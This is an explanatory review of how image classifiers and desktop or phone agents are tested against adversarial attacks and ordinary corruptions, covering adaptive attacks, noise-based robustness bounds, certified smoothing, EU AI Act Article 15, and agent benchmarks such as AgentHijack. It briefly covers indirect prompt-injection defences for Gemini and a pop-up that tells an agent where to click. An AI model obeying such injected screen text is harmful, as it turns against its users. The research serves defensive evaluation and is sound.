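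*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) argues that a result against a fixed attack matters only to the extent that the attack would be expected to find errors that exist. Suppose four in five new defences have a weakness, and an attack finds half of those weaknesses. If the attack fails against a new defence, the chance that the defence has a weakness drops from 80% to 67%. If the attack finds only one weakness in ten, the tester learns almost nothing from a failure, because the chance drops only to 78%.

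For some networks, however, researchers can prove mathematically that no allowed change will alter the answer on a given image. As of 2019, according to Carlini and colleagues, these proofs usually required a specially designed network and covered only small changes. They also apply only to the images examined, so they don't guarantee robustness on other images.

Without a proof, researchers need an attack designed for the specific defence, called an adaptive attack. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines it as an attack constructed after the defence is complete, with full knowledge of how the defence works. If the defenders then change anything, the attacker has to start again. Off-the-shelf attacks are not a substitute because their designers tuned them against older defences. A new defence can hide the information that a standard attack uses to find errors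 without removing any of the errors.

For Gilmer and colleagues, the underlying difference is who goes first. If the attacker must choose a procedure before the defender builds the classifier, the procedure is just another distribution of images, and the defender can collect samples and train on them. If the attacker goes second and can adapt the procedure to the finished classifier, there is no fixed distribution to sample. ImageNet-C is an example of the first case, since its creators fixed the corruptions in advance.

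The history of defences supports the demand for attacks fitted to each defence. By 2018, Gilmer and colleagues had counted 18 published defences that later work had shown to be weaker than reported. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) then got past 13 more, even though their designers had tried to evaluate them with fitted attacks. One of those evaluations had reported very similar results for a fitted attack and for an attacker unaware of the defence. An attacker who knows the defence should almost always do considerably better, so the attack was probably poorly fitted.

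Gilmer and colleagues describe a related sign, "hardness inversion", in which a defence appears to do better against a more powerful attacker. A more powerful attacker can always copy a weaker one, so this result means the search was incomplete. Corruption tests don't need this check because they involve no search.

The problem also affects tests of language models. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) notes that many academic evaluations of defences still use attacks that ignore the defence being tested. The Gemini team therefore ran attacks adapted to the defences. A fixed list of malicious texts gives a baseline, but an attacker who knows the defence can go beyond the list, as with image attacks.

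One defence from 2018, adversarial logit pairing, shows how differently the two kinds of test can turn out. Ian Goodfellow, who worked on it, also proposed a way to decide whether a defence is worth having. If attackers supply a share $a$ of the inputs, overall accuracy is

$$(1-a)\,A_{\text{clean}} + a\,A_{\text{attacked}}$$

A defence that loses 5 points of clean accuracy and gains 45 points under attack reaches break-even when attackers supply 10% of the inputs, because 5/(5 + 45) = 0.1. For logit pairing, the break-even share against an undefended network was 7.1%. But that figure came from one particular ten-step attack, and Hendrycks and Dietterich soon described the defence as bypassed. If a better attack removes most of the gain, attackers must supply a much larger share of the inputs to justify the defence, and if it removes all of the gain, no share justifies the lost clean accuracy.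 Logit pairing had also made predictions steadier on ImageNet-P, and this benefit against ordinary disturbances remained after its security claim failed, which would have been hard to see with a single test for both.

### Which attacker a test represents

A test that uses fitted attacks must still limit what the attacker can do, and Gilmer and colleagues argue that most research had chosen the wrong limits. They define an adversarial example as any input an attacker designs to cause a mistake, so it need not look like a slightly altered photograph, or start from a photograph at all. They then sort attackers by what each may submit and look for a real situation that matches each type.

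| What the attacker may submit | Real or plausible case |
|---|---|
| A given image with a change that nobody can detect | None found |
| A given image with any change that preserves its content | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Anything that does not arouse suspicion | A disguise that gets a banned person past face-recognition cameras and guards |
| Anything that carries a required payload | Spam and malware |
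| Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

The boxing match shows why the first row stayed empty. A pirate has to get past the filter while keeping the match watchable. Viewers will put up with odd cropping or a wide border, so the pirate has no reason to make the change invisible. In many other cases a subtle change would help an attacker, but an attacker who couldn't manage that would make a bigger one.

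Well over fifty papers on defences used what Gilmer and colleagues call the standard rules, under which the attacker receives a random image from the test data and may make only a change that is small by a mathematical measure. The most common justification was a stop sign altered to deceive a self-driving car. Gilmer and colleagues reply that an attacker could knock the sign over or put a bag on it, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. Stop signs also blow over in the wind, so the car has to cope with missing signs anyway.

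The mathematical size of a change is also a poor measure of how visible it is. Shifting a whole photograph sideways by one pixel is hard to notice, but for most images it counts as a large change under the usual measures. Raising the limit on perturbation size enough to include this shift would also allow changes that anyone can see.

Gilmer and colleagues tested the leading defence of the time, by Mądry and colleagues, on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Nobody had broken the defence within the limits it was designed for. When an attacker could alter the background freely while leaving the digit readable, its accuracy fell to 0%. A much cruder method, drawing a line across the digit at a random angle, took a median of six attempts to cause an error and required no knowledge of the network. Mądry and colleagues had never claimed that the defence would withstand such changes, so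 the experiment doesn't refute their claim, but it shows that the defence offers little protection against an attacker who only needs the digit to stay legible.

Gilmer and colleagues also describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits unmodified images until the classifier gets one wrong. Many defences raise the error rate on clean images, which makes this attack easier. They conclude that researchers who propose a defence should say who the attacker is and why the defence is worth any loss of accuracy on clean images.

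On this argument, a test with tiny pixel changes isn't a corruption test, because the changes aren't a sample of ordinary conditions. It also isn't a security test without further justification, because no realistic attacker is limited to such changes. Goodfellow and two colleagues originally intended them as an easily evaluated toy problem whose solution might carry over to harder ones. By 2018, the best solutions had not carried over to other kinds of attack.

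Carlini and colleagues, who include Goodfellow, partly defend the toy problem of withstanding tiny changes. They accept that a model that passes this test may still be unsafe against realistic attackers, but think that a model that fails it is almost certainly vulnerable to them. This is convincing for attackers who can edit the image file, since they can make the tiny changes too, but less so for someone with spray paint, who can't control individual pixels. Carlini and colleagues also value the test for comparing machines with people, who don't make most of these errors, and this comparison is useful even if there is no attacker.

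### The same division in law and standards

European law similarly separates the two kinds of failure. Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems, which include some used in education and employment, to have appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. On the European Commission's *Article 15* page, the fourth paragraph covers errors, faults and inconsistencies within the system or its surroundings, and mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve robustness. The fifth covers attempts by unauthorised third parties to exploit vulnerabilities, and lists adversarial examples and poisoned training data as cybersecurity matters.

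These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act shortly beforehand. The law firm Garrigues gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems in listed fields such as education and employment, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

The remedies in the fourth paragraph illustrate why the division is useful. If two classifiers each fail on 1% of images, and their failures are independent, both fail together on only 0.01%. Adding a second classifier as a backup is therefore a reasonable protection against ordinary faults. Against an attacker it may do little, because adversarial examples made for one network often work on another. (The independence can break down without an attacker too, since fog covers both cameras at once.)

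Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, read the fourth paragraph as covering unintentional causes and the fifth as covering deliberate ones. The EU's earlier Cybersecurity Act includes both accidents and attacks in its definition of a cyber threat, which covers any potential circumstance, event or action that could harm network and information systems. Dividing by intent can be awkward, because random fog and optimised fog may look the same yet would fall under different paragraphs. The fifth paragraph also lists "model flaws", which can cause trouble without an attacker.

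Nolte and colleagues also note that the two paragraphs set different standards. Systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, but simply "resilient" against attacks. Read literally, the duty on attacks is stricter because it isn't limited to what is possible, yet testing is least able to confirm it. The next sentence of the fifth paragraph softens this duty, as it requires only that measures be appropriate to the circumstances and risks. Under the second paragraph, the Commission must encourage benchmarks for accuracy, robustness and "any other relevant performance metrics", but cybersecurity isn't named. Whether or not the drafters intended it, this omission fits the view that a fixed benchmark suits ordinary faults better than attacks.

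Not everyone who turns the article into tests has kept to the division. *COMPL-AI Framework* (2024), which derives benchmarks for language models from the Act, has one requirement for robustness and predictability and another for resilience to cyberattacks. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) puts changing data, attacks and broken components under a single heading, technical robustness and safety. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) discusses adversarial and non-adversarial robustness separately, and takes the article's protection against interference to cover users as well as third parties. The fifth paragraph is worded more narrowly, because a legitimate user who manipulates a system is not obviously an "unauthorised third party". *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) argues more broadly that the Act leaves robustness underspecified.

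The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) divides the two similarly in its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework of 2023. The framework lists "valid and reliable" and "secure and resilient" as separate characteristics of trustworthy AI, and discusses robustness under the first and adversarial examples under the second. This division does not match Article 15 exactly, because NIST's idea of resilience also covers unexpected events that nobody caused on purpose. Some researchers now make the same division for agents, including a Princeton group whose study of agent reliability leaves out attacks.

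These categories show that regulators and engineers find the distinction practical. It helps divide work between security and reliability teams, which have different skills and look for different things. The categories are not evidence that the failures have different causes.

### The objection that separate tests hide a shared cause

Separate tests for corruptions and attacks, each with its own team and score, could measure the same defect twice. A team that works only on attacks might then keep patching individual weaknesses when the remedy is a classifier that makes fewer mistakes in general.

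Some of the evidence comes from Gilmer and colleagues, who proved that if a classifier makes any ordinary errors on the synthetic dataset mentioned above, small changes can turn typical correct inputs into errors. The networks they trained were already close to the greatest robustness possible for their error rates. Making them more robust would have required a large cut in ordinary errors, which most defences for photographs had not achieved. Others have since extended this geometric argument to the errors that classifiers make on noisy photographs.

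Gilmer and colleagues also recommend something close to a corruption test for security work. Because worst-case measurements had so often proved wrong, they consider accuracy on types of transformation held out from training more reliable, though still limited. An attacker can draw random lines without any optimisation, and a classifier that fails against random changes will also fail against someone who chooses carefully among the same changes. This is easier to overlook when the two tests are in separate reports.

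Even if the two kinds of error have one cause, a defender of separate tests can still want both, because the tests differ in sensitivity. At an error rate of $10^{-8}$, a tester would need about 100 million random images to expect a single failure, while the adversary in the synthetic experiment found failures reliably. The shared cause is also less certain outside that experiment. According to Gilmer and colleagues, nobody had shown as of 2018 that the same tight link between ordinary error and robustness holds for image datasets.

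## The view that both tests reveal one weakness

Gilmer and colleagues had linked attacks to ordinary errors only on a synthetic dataset. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) extended the argument to photographs in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*. This time they counted the errors a classifier makes on images with added random noise. Gaussian noise is one of the fifteen corruptions in ImageNet-C, so their argument connects a corruption score to the size of the smallest successful attack. They concluded that the two research communities were working on essentially the same problem in different ways.

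The switch to noisy images matters because a classifier can probably make errors on clean photographs without being vulnerable to small attacks. In *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021) estimated from the distribution of CIFAR-10 images that an imperfect classifier could withstand changes of up to 8/255 on more than 93% of the images. They didn't build such a classifier, but the estimate suggests that something other than the geometry of clean images makes existing networks vulnerable.

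### From an error rate to a distance

Let the error set $E$ be the set of all possible images that the classifier gets wrong. A corruption test with noise estimates how often a noisy image lands in $E$. Ford and colleagues assume that noise leaves the correct label unchanged. An adversarial test searches for the point of $E$ nearest to the clean image. For a set of arbitrary shape, neither the frequency of errors under noise nor the distance to the nearest error determines the other.

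They do determine each other if the classifier is linear. Its boundary is then a flat plane, and $E$ is a half-space, which is everything on the far side of the plane. Suppose a clean image lies at distance $d$ from the plane, and Gaussian noise adds an independent random amount with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each pixel value. However many pixels there are, the part of the noise that points straight at the plane is itself normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. The noisy image crosses the plane when this part exceeds $d$. The error rate is therefore $\mu = \Phi(-d/\sigma)$, where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $t$, and solving for the distance gives

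$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

On a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, $\sigma = 0.1$ is about 25 brightness steps out of 255. If the classifier gets 1% of the noisy copies wrong at this noise level, $\Phi^{-1}(0.01)$ is about −2.33, and the nearest error is at distance 0.23.

The number of pixels doesn't appear in this formula, but it does affect the length of the noise, which is typically $\sigma\sqrt{n}$ for an image with $n$ values. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so a typical noise vector has length $0.1 \times 388$, or about 39. That is roughly 167 times the distance to the nearest error, which is 0.23. Shifting about 3,500 of the values by one brightness step each produces a change of that length.

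Robustness to noise and vulnerability to small attacks both follow from the same 1% error rate. Of a noise vector of length 39, only about 0.1 typically points towards the plane or away from it. The rest moves the image parallel to the plane, which doesn't change the classification, so the classifier is right on 99% of very grainy images. An attacker puts the whole change into the one direction that matters, so a change of length 0.23 is enough to cause an error. In three dimensions, noise of the same strength would have a length of about 0.17, and an error at 0.23 would not be surprising.

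Better accuracy under noise increases the distance to the nearest error only slowly. To double it to about 0.47, the error rate would have to fall from 1% to less than two in a million. Ford and colleagues calculate that even for much stronger noise ($\sigma = 0.6$), the error rate would have to be below $10^{-15}$ for the nearest error to be more than 5 away.

### Why a flat boundary is the best case

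Part of the formula still applies to neural networks, even though their boundaries aren't flat, because of the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a theorem from the 1970s. In the older isoperimetric inequality, the circle is the shape that encloses a given area with the shortest perimeter. The Gaussian version measures a set by the probability that a noisy image lands in it, and its optimal shape is a half-space instead of a circle.

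Suppose that a share $\mu$ of the noisy images lies in $E$, and widen $E$ by a distance $\epsilon$ in every direction. The widened set then contains at least the following share of noisy images:

$$\mathbb{P}\big(d(x,E) \le \epsilon\big) \;\ge\; \Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(\mu) + \epsilon/\sigma\big)$$

The two sides are equal when $E$ is a half-space. The right-hand side reaches one half at $\epsilon = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$, the same expression as before. So with $\sigma = 0.1$ and a 1% error rate, at least half of all noisy images are within 0.23 of an error, for any network and any training method. A half-space is the most favourable shape for the error set because it keeps the errors together on one side, whereas errors scattered in many small pockets would be closer to a typical noisy image. To raise the median distance above this limit, developers have to lower the error rate under noise.

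But the theorem measures distance from a noisy image, while attackers usually start from a clean one. A classifier could be right about every image within a distance of 38.96 from a clean photograph and wrong about every image beyond it. With $\sigma = 0.1$, about 1% of the noisy copies would fall beyond that distance. A typical noisy copy would then be only about 0.16 from an error, as the theorem requires, but the clean photograph would be about 39 from one. Conversely, a clean photograph could lie right next to a region of errors too small for random noise to hit. For clean images, then, the half-space formula is a hypothesis about real networks, which Ford and colleagues tested.

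### How closely real networks fit

They tested three classifiers for CIFAR-10 and two for ImageNet, some trained normally and others trained on noisy or adversarial images. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the network got 1% of the noisy copies wrong. They then looked for the nearest error with projected gradient descent, an attack that takes many small steps in directions that raise the loss. Most results were close to the line the half-space formula predicts. The adversarially trained network differed most from the prediction, as its nearest errors were farther away than predicted.

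Ford and colleagues repeated the search from 1,000 noisy copies of each test image, and the median distances to the nearest error found came close to the theoretical maximum. A search can miss the nearest error, so all these distances may be too large. The agreement for clean images was also shown only in aggregate, since each plotted point is the median of 50 images.

Individual photographs fit less well. For a picture of a panda, noise with $\sigma = 0.08$ made an ImageNet network answer "miniature poodle" 0.1% of the time. The formula predicts a poodle error at distance 0.246, and the attack found one at 0.189. But when the attack could aim for any wrong label, it found "indri" (a kind of lemur) at 0.024, about ten times closer than the prediction for the poodle. For a flat boundary at that distance, about 38% of the noisy copies would have to come out as "indri". (In the paper's CIFAR-10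 example, the error was at 0.159 against a printed prediction of 0.081. The printed error rate of 0.21% would actually give 0.114, so it is probably a misprint for 2.1%.)

The formula failed for one network, the MNIST digit classifier by Mądry and colleagues. This network withstands small changes within its limits, but its accuracy under Gaussian noise was 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. It appears to have learned to turn each pixel black or white, which cancels small changes and makes the boundary far from flat. The isoperimetric theorem still holds for this network, but it does not cover the clean digits.

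This exception weakens one of the paper's practical suggestions. Ford and colleagues tested several published ImageNet defences that other researchers had already broken, and found that none improved accuracy under Gaussian noise. They recommend this test as an easy check on new defences because it doesn't require running an attack. The test would have caught those failed defences, but it would also have ruled out the MNIST network, which did protect against attacks within its limits.

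### Random noise, attacks and the cases in between

Three years earlier, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, had studied the same geometry and drawn a more optimistic conclusion. They asked how far an image must move in a random direction before its label changes. If the boundary is nearly flat, this distance is about $\sqrt{n}$ times the length of the smallest attack, or 388 times for a 224 by 224 colour image. They called this a blessing of dimensionality, since a classifier can tolerate random noise even on images close to its boundary. Their factor of 388 is consistent with the 167 above, because the ratio in the half-space model is $\sqrt{n}$ divided by $|\Phi^{-1}(\mu)|$, which gives 388 at an error rate of 16% and 167 at 1%.

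They also examined an attacker who can choose any combination of $m$ random directions. The smallest successful change is then about $\sqrt{n/m}$ times as long as in an unrestricted attack. If $m$ is 1% of $n$, the change is only about ten times as long and may still be invisible. On four combinations of network and dataset, measured lengths averaged within 10% of this prediction, and within 4% for the two ImageNet networks. In a demonstration, they allowed only faint overlaid copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016". The photograph looked unchanged, but the network classified it as a pineapple. A disturbance can therefore be mostly random and slightly adversarial, so it doesn't fit a strict division into two families.

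More recent measurements appear at first to contradict the shared-weakness view. In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) found attacks that fooled a ResNet-50 on 94.2% of the ImageNet photographs they tried. They applied 2,000 random perturbations, up to ten times as large as the attack, to each of these photographs, and only 2.5% of the photographs were misclassified even once. They conclude that random noise is a very inefficient way to test whether an attack exists.

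The half-space model makes the same prediction. Noise ten times as long as the smallest attack would cross a flat boundary less than once in $10^{300}$ tries. If the attack has length 0.23, such noise changes each pixel value by about one and a half brightness steps, far less than the noise in the worked example. Since 2.5% of the photographs did fail, either the boundary near them isn't flat or the attack missed a much closer error. Accuracy under weak noise is therefore almost no evidence about attacks, though a measurable error rate under strong noise is evidence of nearby errors.

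### Turning accuracy under noise into a guarantee

Noise can offer proof of safety if developers change the classifier. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start with any base classifier and build a smoothed one from it. To label an image, the smoothed classifier makes many noisy copies, runs the base classifier on each, and returns the most common answer. If the base classifier gives that answer on at least a share $p$ of the copies, with $p$ above one half, no change shorter than

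$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the smoothed classifier's answer. (A more general version also uses the share of the second most common answer.)

In the proof, an attacker moves the image by $\delta$, and the whole cloud of noisy copies moves with it. Among all base classifiers that give the winning answer on a share $p$ of the original cloud, the one that loses most from this move is again a half-space classifier, with its boundary perpendicular to $\delta$. Its share falls to $\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \|\delta\|/\sigma\big)$, which stays above one half as long as $\delta$ is shorter than $R$. Any other base classifier keeps at least as large a share, so the winning answer keeps its majority.

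With $\sigma = 0.1$ and $p = 0.99$, the guaranteed radius is again 0.23. For a linear base classifier, smoothing changes no answers, and $R$ is exactly the distance to the boundary. For a real network, smoothing takes a majority vote over noisy copies of the image, which overrides small pockets of errors nearby that noise rarely hits. The guarantee therefore applies to the smoothed classifier and not to the original.

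Cohen and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on noisy images and smoothed them, with these results on 500 ImageNet photographs:

| Noise level $\sigma$ | Correct without attack (%) | Length of change | Correct and guaranteed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67 | 0.5 | 49 |
| 0.50 | 57 | 1.0 | 37 |
| 0.50 | 57 | 2.0 | 19 |
| 1.00 | 44 | 3.0 | 12 |

A change of length 1.0 could shift 1,000 pixel values by 8 brightness steps each. More noise extends the guarantee to larger changes but lowers ordinary accuracy. The method is also slow, because nobody can compute $p$ exactly for a neural network, so it must be estimated from many noisy copies of the image. Certifying one ImageNet photograph took 100,000 copies and 110 seconds, and left up to a 0.1% chance that the stated radius was wrong. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, the certified radius cannot exceed about $3.8\sigma$.

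Sutton and colleagues object that noise-based certification needs huge samples. That is a fair objection to using noise to search for errors in an existing network, but smoothing doesn't need to find rare failures, because a lower failure rate among the noisy copies gives a larger certified radius.

Later work kept the vote and improved the base classifier. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022) cleans each noisy copy with an off-the-shelf diffusion model, a type of image generator that learns by removing noise, before an ordinary classifier labels it. This gave better guarantees than any earlier method for changes of length up to 2 to ImageNet images. Diffusion models estimate the noise with small errors, and *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) trains the classifier to handle those errors, which raised the best guaranteed accuracy again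 on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

### A request to widen what robustness means

The noise argument holds that attacks succeed because classifiers handle noise badly. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) objects that this doesn't explain why they handle noise badly. It proposes that classifiers learn to rely on patterns in images that predict the label but that a small change can destroy.

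Justin Gilmer, who worked on the noise paper, and Dan Hendrycks, who built ImageNet-C with Dietterich, replied in a published comment the same year. They regard this explanation as a special case of the view, already accepted by researchers on distribution shift, that models rely on superficial patterns that happen to work on the training data. As an example, they cite networks trained and tested on photographs filtered to leave only the finest detail. The filtered photographs look plain grey to people, but the networks reach 50% accuracy on ImageNet.

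Gilmer and Hendrycks therefore ask adversarial researchers to stop concentrating on tiny, gradient-based changes and to connect their work to distribution shift more broadly, using harder and more varied test sets. They argue that an attacker will always find errors while models remain fragile under such shifts. They also warn that training against tiny changes can make a model worse at handling some ordinary corruptions, so a shared weakness may need more than one fix. The researchers they were answering agreed that models should withstand a much broader set of changes, but kept their own explanation and pointed out that fragility under noise could itself come from useful but delicate patterns.

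The shared weakness doesn't cover every kind of ordinary error. In *When adversarial examples are excusable*, Kindermans and Staats (2022) compared ordinary test errors with adversarial errors on a controlled visual task with a known boundary between the classes. Ordinary errors lay close to that boundary, on images that people also find difficult. Adversarial errors occurred almost everywhere and were often obvious mistakes. This result counts against tracing adversarial errors to errors on clean images, but Ford and colleagues trace them to errors under noise.

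### Where the mathematics stops

Everything above depends on Gaussian noise. Prescott and colleagues extend the isoperimetric inequality to Gaussian noise that is stronger in some directions than in others, and *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (2018) relates distance to sparse and correlated noise. These extensions don't cover fog or contrast changes. Lowering a photograph's contrast involves no randomness, so each severity gives a single image that the classifier gets either right or wrong, and there is no error rate to put into the formula. Fog does vary at random, but it changes neighbouring pixels together and doesn't follow a Gaussian distribution.

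A network trained on noise can do much worse when that noise is slightly altered. Ford and colleagues trained an ImageNet network on Gaussian noise and tested it on the same corruption at the highest severity. It scored 57% when they added the noise directly in memory, but 10% on the published ImageNet-C files, where JPEG compression had altered the noise in ways that are hard to see.

The theorem has no direct counterpart for software agents. It requires a space in which every disturbance has a length and a direction, and a known distribution of noise over that space. A failed tool call, meaning a request to another program that returns an error, has neither. A pop-up changes pixels, but it replaces a whole region of the screen, and its effect depends largely on its text. If random pop-ups make an agent fail in 1% of episodes, an attacker who can choose among the same pop-ups can probably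 make it fail more often. But no known inequality lets us predict from that 1% that a much smaller change to the screen would also make the agent fail.

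## The view that corruption suites carry over to software agents

Researchers who hold this view expect the method of ImageNet-C to work for agents too. A corruption suite needs only a list of ordinary disturbances, tasks to apply them to and an average score, all of which desktop tasks can supply. It doesn't need a theorem about distances. The most direct attempt is AgentHijack, which Sun and colleagues built on the OSWorld desktop tasks and presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026.

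### From recorded screenshots to live tasks

*GUI-Robust* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2025), an earlier benchmark, tested agents on recorded screens. It contains 5,318 tasks from 392 websites and desktop programs, collected mostly by recording volunteers at work. In 200 of these tasks something goes wrong: an action has no effect, a page loads slowly, the connection drops, or a login page, captcha, advertisement or cookie notice appears. At each step, the agent sees a recorded screenshot and must name the next action, much like answering a question about a picture. It succeeds at a task only if every action and click position matches the recording.

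UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that ByteDance trained to operate screens, completed 21.61% of a sample of normal tasks and 4.73% of the abnormal ones. The two sets contained different tasks, so the abnormal ones may have been harder for other reasons. The format also counts a valid route as a failure if it differs from the recording. However, it handles the problem of solvability sensibly. The correct action can be to wait or to ask a human for help, so even a task with a dead connection has a right response.

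Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) moved testing to live Android apps in *D-GARA*. When certain words appear on the screen, their software interrupts the agent with a working dialog, such as a request for location access. Accepting takes the agent to the settings menu, from which it has to navigate back, and refusing closes the app. Each agent attempted the same 152 tasks with and without interruptions.

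Without interruptions, GPT-4o and the much smaller Qwen2.5-VL-7B both completed 69.08% of the tasks. When interruptions were added, GPT-4o completed 60.53% and Qwen2.5-VL-7B only 46.05%. This is good evidence for testing agents under corruption, because the clean scores did not predict the difference, just as ImageNet accuracy did not predict that DenseNet-121 would handle corruptions better than ResNet-50.

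The effect of an interruption can depend heavily on whether the agent can dismiss it. Most agents closed an update notice and carried on, so Chen and colleagues also tested dialogs that offered only the harder option, such as installing the update. Among tasks that Qwen2.5-VL-7B could complete undisturbed, its success rate was 96.15% when it could dismiss the dialog and 41.27% when it could not.

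### Three places where a corruption can enter

AgentHijack adapts the ImageNet-C definition to the loop in which an agent observes, acts and observes again. Let $x$ be the written task, $y$ the desired final condition of the computer and $s_T$ the actual one. Corruption robustness is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{c \sim C,\;(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\mathcal{R}\big(s_T = y \;\big|\; x,\, (c(\mathcal{S}),\, c(\mathcal{O}),\, \mathcal{A},\, c(\mathcal{T}))\big)\Big]$$

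A corruption $c$ can alter the state $\mathcal{S}$, the observation $\mathcal{O}$ or the transition $\mathcal{T}$, but not the reward $\mathcal{R}$, the available actions $\mathcal{A}$ or the written task. Symbols other than $c$ have the same meaning as in OSWorld. *OS-SPEAR* (2026), a toolkit for testing similar agents, also alters the instruction and the agent's record of earlier steps, and the AgentPerturb suite alters text and tools.

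Sun and colleagues apply nine corruptions to each of OSWorld's 369 tasks, which gives 3,321 corrupted tasks. The table shows the default settings and the results for UI-TARS-1.5-7B, the best of the nine models they tested. It scored 24.21% on the uncorrupted tasks.

| What it disturbs | Corruption | Default setting | Score (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | Pop-up | Draws a window a quarter the size of the screen | 10.28 | 13.93 |
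| Observation | Resolution change | Halves the screenshot's width and height | 11.69 | 12.52 |
| Observation | Marks | Draws 50 red stars | 23.31 | 0.90 |
| Observation | Subtitle | Draws a line of text at the bottom | 22.75 | 1.46 |
| Observation | Multiple apps | Opens an unrelated program at the start | 19.25 | 4.96 |
| Transition | Accidental touch | Clicks a random button at step 3 | 22.54 | 1.67 |
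| Transition | App minimisation | Minimises every window at step 3 | 20.84 | 3.37 |
| State | Network error | Blocks outside connections | 22.02 | 2.19 |
| State | Verification | Locks the screen before the start | 10.48 | 13.73 |

The grouping is loose in places. Opening another program changes the state of the computer as well as the picture, though Sun and colleagues count it as a visual disturbance. The other four visual corruptions exist only in the screenshot. An agent that clicks "OK" on the drawn pop-up really clicks whatever lies underneath, and it has no means of closing the window. (The pop-up code comes from a study of attacks on agents, and the default text tells the agent where to click.)

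Drawing the window on the screenshot leaves the computer unchanged, which should help keep tasks solvable unless the window hides a button the agent needs. The paper's settings allow this, but in its printed algorithm the same setting has the opposite meaning. The resolution test may also make tasks unsolvable. The printed algorithm shrinks the screenshot but not the real screen, so even a perfectly aimed click would land in the wrong place unless other code converts the agent's click positions back to full size.

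The locked screen is harder to defend as a test of robustness, because the prompt for general-purpose models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro includes the computer's password and the prompt for the UI-TARS models doesn't. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell only from 8.11% to 7.81%, whereas UI-TARS-1.5-7B lost more than half its score, probably in part because it didn't have the password.

Some of the remaining 10.48% may not be real success either. OSWorld includes tasks that are impossible by design, where the right answer is to declare failure. *ARPO* (Lu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) describes a common practice of entering that answer automatically when an agent runs out of steps. Without this practice, UI-TARS-1.5-7B's score fell from 23.5% to 18.2%. Sun and colleagues' clean score is close to the higher figure, so they probably followed the practice. If so, an agent stuck at a locked screen until the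 step limit would still gain about 5 percentage points.

AgentHijack also has simpler scoring than ImageNet-C. The main results use one strength per corruption instead of five, though in separate experiments that vary the strength for some types, scores fall as strength rises. All nine corruptions count equally, whereas D-GARA includes more network and battery warnings on the grounds that these are the most common interruptions.

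### Which drops are large enough to interpret

UI-TARS-1.5-7B scored 24.21% without corruption and averaged 18.13% across the nine corruptions, a drop of 6.1 points, or 25% in relative terms. Pop-ups, resolution changes and the locked screen account for almost three quarters of the total loss. Sun and colleagues compare the clean score with a higher average, 18.74%, which includes the clean score as a tenth value.

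Many of the other drops may be chance. If each task counts as a success or a failure, the standard error of the clean score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.2421 \times (1-0.2421)}{369}} \approx 0.022$$

or 2.2 points. If the clean and corrupted runs used two separate samples of tasks, the standard error of the difference would be about 3.1 points, and a drop would have to exceed about 6 points to stand out at the usual 95% level.

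Both runs use the same tasks, however, so differences in difficulty between tasks largely cancel out. What matters is how many tasks change from success to failure or back. With $h$ and $r$ again as the shares that go from right to wrong and from wrong to right, the drop $h - r$ over $n$ tasks has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{h + r - (h-r)^2}{n}}$$

Suppose an extra program on the screen makes UI-TARS-1.5-7B fail 18 tasks it had completed and changes no other results. Its success rate then drops by 4.9 points with a standard error of about 1.1, which is clear evidence of harm. If the model instead fails 55 tasks it had completed but completes 37 it had failed, the drop is the same, but the standard error is 2.6 points and the evidence is weak.

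Sun and colleagues publish only the totals, which don't show which of these cases applies. Chen and colleagues give enough figures to work it out for their own test. Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 122 of the 152 Android tasks without interruptions and 104 with them. It completed only 90 tasks under both conditions, so 32 were completed only without interruptions and 14 only with them. The standard error of the 11.8-point drop is 4.4 points, only slightly less than the 5.0 points that separate samples of tasks would give. An interruption seldom makes a task easier, so most of the 14 gains were probably luck.

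Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which reproduces results from the OSWorld team, gives a rough measure of how much UI-TARS-1.5-7B's score varies by chance. Over two runs of up to 15 steps per task, the model averaged 24.5% with a standard deviation of 1.2 points. The difference between two such runs has a standard deviation of 1.7 points, so a drop would have to exceed about 3.3 points to be distinguishable from chance. However, two runs give a poor estimate of the standard deviation. With higher step limits, it was about 2.2 points, which brings the threshold back to about 6 points.

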